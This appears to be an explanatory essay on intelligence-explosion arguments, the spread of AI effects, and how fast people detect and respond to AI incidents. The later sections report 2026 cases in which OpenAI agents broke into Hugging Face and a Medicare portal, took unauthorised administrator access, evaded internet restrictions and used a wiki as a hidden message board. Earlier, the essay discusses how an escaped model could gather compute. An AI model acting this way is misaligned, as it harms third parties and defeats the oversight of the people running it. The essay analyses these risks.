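A tool that made every researcher twice as productive could double the pace of research once, without any further acceleration. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. METR measured a change in speed over a single year, which is too short a period to distinguish a one-time speedup from continuing acceleration with confidence.

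Anthropic also kept adding chips during that year. Claude became a better research assistant partly because of better software and partly because of more computing power. A software-only explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips, so the measurements do not directly show whether r, the return on software research, is above or below one.

Cotra thinks the doubling still implies a very large effect on researchers. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. By the same arithmetic, software would have to improve two and a half times as fast if it had contributed two-thirds. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the gain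 in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, she estimates a fourfold to ninefold gain in labour.

She then raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers need increasing help to keep the same pace. Her result is close to the 12-fold gain that employees report, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labour gain required depends heavily on the true speed-up. METR considers speed-ups of both 1.3 and 3 possible. If software and compute contribute equally, the first would require a labour gain of only about 2.6, and the second a gain of 25 (arithmetic).

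Davidson, whose earlier work for Forethought estimated r, separates two conclusions in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects AI systems to take over all AI research much sooner than he did before, because they are already better at it than he had realised and are improving faster. He has changed his mind less about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. For that, he considers three links in the loop:

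- **From capability to labour.** A moderate rise in test scores at Anthropic seems to have brought a large increase in useful research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
- **From labour to research effort.** Extra labour has already raised the pace without more rapid growth in computing power. This makes the link stronger than he thought, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still weaken it later.
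- **From research effort to capability.** Some recent progress came from better training methods, which suggests that AI was easier to improve than he had assumed. He revises his estimate of this link only a little.

Davidson concludes that the loop could still go either way. METR's team is more worried about further acceleration, because it saw no strong diminishing returns. It also found no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would block progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the finding. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders cannot judge how close any of these limits might be.

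### Computing power for experiments

Computing power for experiments is the obstacle economists have studied most closely. A researcher can think of a new training method in an afternoon, but has to train at least a small model to find out whether it works. If AI supplies a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace computing power. Researchers with little computing power can run smaller tests, examine the results more carefully or discard weak ideas before testing them. Labour and computing power are substitutes if these methods work well. They are complements if every useful idea needs a large experiment however much thought goes into it, in which case the scarcer of the two limits progress.

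Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift from one input to the other when their relative price changes. The inputs are substitutes if the value is above one and complements if it is below one. Cotra's calculation uses exactly one. The table shows how much total research effort increases when labour grows and computing power stays the same, using a standard economic formula in which both inputs start with equal weight (arithmetic).

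| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | none |

The last three rows are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, but they differ greatly with a thousand times. A company could therefore double its pace with AI assistance, as Anthropic seems to have done, and still hit a firm limit later. Cotra's estimate that software now improves two and a half to three times as fast would be hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.5, but not with one of 0.8. Davidson similarly thinks that METR's findings rule out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but leave open the more plausible view that the shortage begins to matter later.

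Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and analysed it in two ways, which gave opposite results.

The baseline version counts the computing power that each company used for research. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per researcher. This shift gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes and that a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

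The alternative version assumes that researchers learn what they need only from experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so much between 2014 and 2024 that each such experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. Companies did not replace these experiments with more researchers. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is close to zero, and extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

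The disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If a method that helps a small model usually helps a large one too, then better algorithms mean each test needs less compute, and a fixed stock of chips can run more tests. But some methods may work only above a certain size, which Davidson gives as a reason progress might slow if developers could not keep increasing the scale of training. The data cover only four companies over ten years, which is too little to settle the question, and they come from a period when people did the research. AI systems doing the research might choose experiments better than people do, or they might produce so many ideas that testing limits progress even more.

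### Research judgement

Some parts of research may take longer to automate than others. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue. Developers therefore still need people to decide which questions are worth the computing power. That decision gets harder as experiments become easier to set up, because there are more results to interpret and more options to compare.

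This limit differs from a shortage of chips because better AI could remove it. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, and Anthropic's automation index rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that AI will automate judgement as quickly as it automated easier tasks, and there is little evidence for that yet.

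### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that rapid growth in machine intelligence could last long enough to produce an intelligence explosion, whatever happens in its early stages. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary and that its defenders have not provided the strong evidence it needs. The paper circulated as a working paper in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and later appeared in *Philosophical Studies*.

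One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He points out that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Defenders of the explosion argument accept this, but reply that the AI workforce would grow along with the software. Estimates of r already account for both effects, and they leave Thorstad's outcome possible without showing that it is likely.

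Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only a linear rise in the playing strength of programs. But chess ratings are built so that every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The same progress can look slow or explosive depending on whether someone plots the rating or the odds, and neither measures how much power an AI system would have outside the game. This weakens both Thorstad's argument and attempts to infer an explosion from a rising benchmark index.

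Thorstad's other objections are that a process with many necessary steps can go only as fast as its slowest one, and that chips cannot keep shrinking forever. The second matters less to a software-only explosion, which would use existing chips. METR did not find strong diminishing returns in 2026, which counts somewhat against Thorstad's expectations, but a single year of doubled progress does not show whether acceleration can continue through many doublings.

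### What researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR later measured. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected AI systems to develop gradually from assistants into independent developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. The company researchers know more about the newest systems, but they also work where belief in rapid progress is common, so the difference does not show which group is right.

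Seventeen of the interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. METR's study suggests that this already makes measurement harder. Anthropic's speed-up is much clearer when its unreleased models are included, but outsiders couldn't see those models' scores until METR published its findings.

*When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a similar disagreement at an expert workshop. Some participants expected each advance in automation to speed up the next, while others expected progress to slow at the tasks that AI could not do. They disagreed largely because they made different assumptions about how research works, so the same evidence could fit both views. For example, someone who expects a bottleneck later can accept that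 Anthropic's pace has doubled and still predict that it will level off.

Some forecasters have nevertheless changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR published its study, he said he had been seriously wrong and that the findings made superintelligence within one to two years look much more likely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had earlier put the chance of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. That date has not yet passed, and AI that doubles the pace of progress on well-specified tasks is still far less capable than the system that forecast described.

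## How would a jump in one laboratory affect the whole world?

A sudden gain in capability at first changes only what happens on one company's chips. The argument's third premise is that the result reaches the whole world wherever it began, but many versions of the argument omit the steps in between. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky moves straight from an AI's rapid growth to its power over everyone's future. The table lists the main ways the effect could spread from the laboratory to everyone else, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are rough judgements.

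| Channel | What has to happen first | How long it then takes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying software over a network | The software gets out, and other machines are able to run it | Minutes for a small program, hours to weeks for a large AI model |
| Cyber attack | Someone finds a flaw that many machines share | Minutes to days |
| Release to users | The developer decides to release the system | About a day to reach users, years to change how they work |
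| Persuasion | People talk to the system or read what it writes | Days to months |
| New technology, including weapons | Experiments succeed and someone makes the product | Months for a pathogen, years or decades for most products |
| Economic or military dominance | One side turns better AI into wealth or force | Months to years |

### The Slammer worm

A computer worm called Slammer showed on 25 January 2003 that software can spread around the world before anyone has time to react. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without help from users. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, Slammer had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses and thought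 the true number was higher.

Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft's database software and was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Each copy picked internet addresses at random and sent itself to them in a single packet of data. Most earlier worms had to wait for a reply from each target, but Slammer did not, so it could send packets as fast as the infected machine's connection allowed. The number of machines infected by Code Red, a 2001 worm that had to wait for replies, took about 37 minutes to double.

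If the Slammer worm had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. It took longer because many packets went to machines that already had the worm, and because the copies used up the bandwidth they needed to spread. The bandwidth limit slowed Slammer after about three minutes, but the worm still infected most of the vulnerable machines.

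Many network operators began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues found that this reduced the load on networks but did nothing to limit the infection, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. Microsoft had published a fix about six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it. Slammer contained no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

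### A model is much larger than a worm

Slammer spread quickly because tens of thousands of ordinary servers could already run it. The most capable AI models need much more computing power, but the size of their files would not delay an escape or a theft for long. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, would be about 2.5 billion times the size of Slammer's packet. A fast data-centre connection of ten gigabits per second could copy it in under 15 minutes.

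Running the copy is harder. A model of that size does not fit into the memory of any single AI chip in wide use, so it needs several expensive chips working together. Most of these chips are in data centres whose owners charge for their use and can notice unpaid use. An escaped model would have to rent, steal or take over enough computing power for every copy, which could take days or weeks. This gets easier as models become cheaper to run, but Slammer's speed is not evidence that a leading model could spread to 75,000 machines in ten minutes.

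However, a model's work could spread even if the model stayed on its developer's chips. The model could write and release a program as small as the Slammer worm, and that program would need no AI chips. The shortage of chips would limit how many attacks the model could plan at once, but not how fast each one spread.

The slow part of a cyber attack is therefore the preparation. An attacker has to find one or more flaws that together affect enough machines, and then write a program that exploits them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, but a worldwide attack is much harder. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology*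 (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). But a fix protects only the machines where someone has installed it, as Slammer showed.

Some writers apply the timescale of a cyber attack to much slower processes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that attacks on infrastructure, bioweapons and control of resources could follow within hours. Slammer makes hours plausible for an attack on computer networks. But someone has to make a bioweapon in a laboratory, and most resources have owners and guards, so the claim needs a separate argument for those effects. Vinge's speculation about the first day or two also rested on analogy. Even if the system improved within hours, the rest of the world could take longer to change.

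### Release and persuasion

Hundreds of millions of people use AI models that run on the developers' own computers. A developer can switch all its users to a new model within a day, without anyone having to install it. But during an intelligence explosion, it might prefer to keep its best systems for research instead of releasing them. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected developers to do this more often. The public would then keep using older models and would not see the gap between those and the developer's best systems widen.

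People can have access to a new system and still use it for little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) reports that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. According to that report, AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet about five, but its use was still concentrated in a few regions and tasks.

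A fault in a new model can spread faster than the model's benefits because the fault affects everyone who already relies on the service. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, but they see the concentration of power that would make this possible as the bigger problem.

Persuasion takes longer because people have to change their minds and then act. Elections and laws also have their own schedules. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Tests of AI persuasion do not settle this, because participants usually have little at stake. In one test they describe, people were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly, so the result is weak evidence of whether an AI system could talk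 someone into a dangerous act. A global effect might not require mass persuasion, though, since Vinge's "helpful advice" would have to convince only the people guarding the machine.

### A century of technology in a few years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI systems able to replace human researchers could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. They think a century of progress within a decade is more likely than not. Their claim covers technology in general, including medicine, energy and weapons.

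The argument starts with the total research done by people and AI systems. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The effort AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of running them grows tenfold. This growth makes little difference to the total while AI systems can do only a small part of the research. But once they do as much as people, the total begins to grow at close to the AI rate.

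MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, after allowing for diminishing returns to research, a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, almost doubling every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which is 1,000 times the raised requirement. That scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not speed up its own software development, so their conclusion does not depend on a software-only explosion.

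One thought experiment compresses the century after 1925 into ten years, so that about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if technology advanced at its normal speed but they were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of the calculation, because raising the requirement by a fixed amount assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for slow experiments. If the two are complements, as computing power and labour may be in AI research, extra thinking eventually adds almost nothing, even at 1,000 times the necessary amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could design much better experiments, run simulations and learn more from existing data. They also argue that overall progress does not have to wait for the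 slowest field, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as they do now. That makes a high average rate of progress more believable, but a century's worth of progress in mathematics alone would not change most people's lives.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, most respondents gave at least about even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of human-level AI. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after reaching human level. Many experts therefore take rapid technological change seriously, but their forecasts are not evidence that factories or laboratories could keep up.

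Weapons could affect the whole world without large-scale production. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, though someone would still have to develop and build them. An engineered pathogen has to be made in a laboratory, but once released it copies itself. China reported the first cases of COVID-19 at the end of December 2019, and by 11 March 2020 the World Health Organization had counted cases in 114 countries. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but Chan and colleagues point out that people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

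### How a small lead could become decisive

Bostrom argued that the length of a takeoff determines whether the leading project can gain a decisive advantage. If takeoff lasts a few days, a project that is a few months ahead finishes before any rival has started. If takeoff lasts decades, rivals have time to copy the leader's methods and catch up. If it lasts months or years, the leader may or may not gain a decisive advantage.

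Suppose two developers have the same number of chips, but one is three months ahead in software. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress is ten times faster, the same three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the leader's software is about 100 times as efficient. The leader can then run about 100 times as many AI researchers of the same quality.

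MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if growth keeps accelerating, a country's or company's small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when its rivals follow the same path. The advantage lasts only as long as the rapid growth does. If the leader's software stops improving, the rival reaches the same level three months later, so the leader has to use its advantage before then.

AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts that anyone could keep a decisive lead, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, *Why They Disagree*). If the rival in the example above could copy each improvement after one month instead of three, the leader's software would be about 1.2 times as efficient as the rival's at today's pace, but still nearly five times as efficient at ten times the pace. Copying can therefore prevent a decisive lead only if it speeds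 up along with research, and secrecy would make that harder.

The laboratory would also have to turn its advantage in software into power in the outside world. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union but never gained control over every other country. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country or company could secure scarce minerals, claim the best sites for power plants or influence regulation in its favour. But these moves require contracts, construction or political approval, so they would take months or years and give rivals time to object.

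Military use could be a shorter route to worldwide effects. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a fast enough loop of AI improving AI could give whoever controls the resulting superintelligence a "strategic monopoly". *Three types of intelligence explosion* predicts that a software-only explosion would most likely start in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. An explosion that also involved chip manufacturing and the rest of industry would spread power more widely, because more countries would control something the process needed.

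The effects could become global before anyone has a decisive lead. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict. A government that expects a rival to become unstoppable in a few months has a reason to act now, even if its forecast is wrong.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the underlying methods improve very quickly. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt that product each have their own speed limit. In their view, AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so a laboratory breakthrough has little effect until organisations use it.

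Their main historical example is electricity. For almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors brought little measurable gain in productivity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines, hired and trained workers differently, and gave them more autonomy. They learned to do this through trial and error in one industry after another.

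Adoption can be even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour, for example to assess the risk of crime or child abuse, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool for warning hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was relying partly on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

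Learning from the real world also takes time. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn by crashing millions of times. Much of what organisations know is not written down, and privacy rules can prevent companies from sharing the rest. New drugs and economic policies require experiments on people, which societies are right to limit.

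Factories and supply chains add further delays. Suppose a new product normally takes two years of research and design, then eight years of trials and construction. If AI did the research and design instantly, the product would still take eight years. Better designs might shorten the trials or require a simpler factory, but someone would still have to order the parts, build the plant and wait for trial results.

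The essay leaves out military AI because that involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis, so it does not answer the argument that a state could use a short lead in AI to gain a decisive military advantage. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that "normal" does not mean predictable. They want institutions to build the resilience to respond to effects nobody foresaw. A critic replies in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, they may not follow the path of earlier technologies later on.

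### What could get around these delays

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that very capable AI could remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption by adapting itself to each organisation, learning on the job and solving problems that hold up its deployment. If so, electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread, since an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. But even if an AI system can redesign a factory, rebuilding it still takes permission and money. According to the same source, the current evidence is ambiguous, because people have taken up AI unusually quickly while its effect on the wider economy remains hard to see. That could mean that AI is being integrated slowly, or that large gains in productivity are still to come.

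AI companies can also adopt new AI systems more easily than other organizations can, because their researchers understand the systems, can change their own working methods and do not have to wait for customers. An intelligence explosion could therefore be well under way while people elsewhere in the economy were still learning to use much older models.

Robots could shorten the physical steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve robots until they can mine materials, assemble machines and build more robots. Industry could then grow without waiting for human labour, and its output might double every few years or even every few months. They expect this growth to start gradually because people would have to help build the first robots. For example, a million robots would have to double about 13 times to reach one for every person on Earth. That would take about 13 years if the number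 doubled every year, or just over three years if it doubled every three months.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI diffuses slowly is weakest for harms that don't require the victims to adopt anything. People don't choose to catch a virus, just as Slammer's victims didn't choose to run the worm. A hospital may spend years testing an AI tool before using it, but an attacker can shut down the hospital's computers in an afternoon. Slow diffusion would therefore delay AI's benefits and defences more than the attacks. Chan and colleagues warn that the order of advances could make this worse, for example if AI systems could help create pathogens before developers had adequate safeguards against misuse.

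## How quickly can people notice, decide and act?

A fault in an AI system can spread widely and still do little harm if people stop it early. After the first sign of a problem, they need time to notice it, find the cause, decide what to do and carry out the decision, for example by shutting down a system. Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents left records detailed enough to measure how long each stage took. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.

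### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and the agents were looking for material that would help them pass. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

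Hugging Face responded quickly. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, two days after they got in. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that OpenAI took another five days to say publicly that the agents were its own. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

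OpenAI took much longer to deal with its own agents. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first signs to 8 May, when an agent in training tried to get around its lack of internet access. The main dates after that were:

- **26 May:** Around this date, staff saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
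- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, then resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **20 July:** A day after another alert, OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face, concluded that its agents were probably responsible and stopped the tests.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family.

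Staff noticed something wrong 18 days after the first sign, but OpenAI took another 55 days to work out how serious it was. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders of incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. Once OpenAI made the connection, it stopped the tests within a day and the main model within five. The company accepts that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

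Broader decisions took about another month. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* adds that the agent also viewed credentials, although OpenAI had told the government it had found no evidence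 of this.

According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 84 days after the intrusion.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

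The government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, found that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

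### Laws and emergency measures

Laws take years to pass and put into effect. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Companies were supposed to start meeting its main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. AI also changed before the law was finished. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models.

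Governments can move much faster in an emergency. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, although the country had confirmed its first cases nearly eight weeks earlier. A regulator that already has the necessary powers may not need a new law. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States followed on 13 March, while investigators were still looking for the cause. But the first crash had happened more than four months earlier, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

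The last column of the table is each response time multiplied by ten. If AI progress were ten times as fast, this is how long the progress made during each response would have taken at the old pace.

| Case | Detection | Finding the cause | Decision and action | Total | Progress at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face stops the intrusion | Within 2 days | 9 days to learn whose agents they were | Access cut on day 2 | 2 days | 3 weeks |
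| OpenAI stops its own agents | 18 days | 55 days | 5 days | 78 days | 2.1 years |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | OpenAI knew the source at once | 30 days to tell the government, 5 more to confirm the flaw | 89 days | 2.4 years |
| United States grounds the Boeing 737 MAX | At once | Still under way at the grounding | 135 days after the first crash, 3 after the second | 135 days | 3.7 years |
| UK Coronavirus Act | From first confirmed cases | Virus already known | 54 days, 6 of them in Parliament | 54 days | 1.5 years |
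| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | From formal proposal | Not applicable | 39 months to come into force, 40 more until the rules apply | 6.6 years | 66 years |

### Fifteen years of progress during one law

If AI progress sped up tenfold, as in Chan and colleagues' estimate, a year's worth would take about five weeks, and an 18-month legislative process would span about 15 years of progress at the old pace. That is the gap between Apple's voice assistant Siri, which was new in 2011, and the agents of 2026 that break into other companies' computers. If legislators began writing rules for systems like Siri, such agents would exist by the time they finished.

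How much AI progress happens while a law is being made depends on when legislators start. Chan and colleagues expect the speed-up to build gradually, so if work on a law began the day AI systems took over all AI research, the 18 months it takes would span only about four years of progress. At the doubled pace METR measured at Anthropic, those 18 months would span three years. Legislators who start early therefore have a much easier task than those who wait until the acceleration is obvious.

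A law can also remain useful while the technology changes. For example, a duty to report serious incidents does not have to mention any particular kind of model. But rules that depend on what AI systems can do, such as a list of dangerous capabilities or a required test, may be out of date before they take effect.

### Why speed alone could remove human control

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, presents speed as a danger in itself ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). The argument has four steps:

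1. Advanced AI may bring very rapid changes in AI, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to make choices that are not random.
3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no meaningful part in them.
4. If people are no longer involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

A choice is random in this sense if it has no connection with what the person wants. A driver who has half a second to pick one of two unfamiliar roads still makes a choice, but does not know where either road leads. Grace and her co-authors compare the problem to a car's stopping distance. Part of that distance is what the car travels before the driver reacts, and better brakes cannot shorten that part. Similarly, an off switch is useful only if someone realises in time that they should use it.

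People could lose control even if no AI system sought power and every system did roughly what its developer asked, because nobody would have time to see the combined effects or change course.

"Speed" could mean that AI systems act faster than the people they replace, that developers produce new AI systems faster, that AI speeds up the development of other technologies, such as weapons, or that society changes faster. The Hugging Face attack is direct evidence that AI systems can act fast, since the agents took thousands of actions over a weekend. METR's study is evidence that developers are producing better systems faster. So far, there is much less evidence that AI is speeding up other technologies or social change as much.

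The second step of the argument is hard to dispute, but the fourth is much less certain. AI Impacts concedes that deliberate steering may not matter much to whether a civilisation survives. People did not plan most of the modern economy, for example, and many of them live well in it. But they had decades to notice problems such as child labour and polluted air and to pass laws against them. An unplanned process may fail if people cannot correct it.

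AI Impacts also grants that the same reasoning would justify fear of many technologies. The telegraph and computerised trading both sped up events without ending human control. The argument therefore holds only if AI-driven events outpace every kind of response available to people, including automatic ones.

Warnings become less useful when AI advances quickly. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who pointed out in 2021 that if highly capable systems arrive soon after the first serious warning incidents, researchers and governments have less time to act on what they learn from those incidents. OpenAI had several warnings in May and June 2026 but did not understand them in time to prevent the attack in July.

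### What outsiders can see

An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside companies, in systems they keep for internal use, so governments and the public could not respond until they learned of it. Even the victims of the 2026 incidents depended on OpenAI for information. Kwon agreed at the Australian hearing that the Medicare intrusion "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board.

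The American congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and received an answer three weeks later, but he complained that it did not include the logs he had asked for (Casar, 2026).

The outside investigation was also narrow. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covered the attack but not the warnings in May and June. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

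A company can have good reasons to delay disclosing an incident. Its first findings may be wrong, and publicizing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. But it also has a commercial reason to stay silent, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason explains a delay. If progress were ten times as fast, a 30-day delay would allow as much progress as ten months did at the old pace.

### The case that people can keep up

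LeCun expects defences to develop along with threats, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. In one of the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he predicts that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as the systems that try to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block such attempts the way spam filters block unwanted email. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that people can recover from a mistake in cybersecurity but not from one that ends in extinction. Koçak and colleagues find that the two disagree mainly about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

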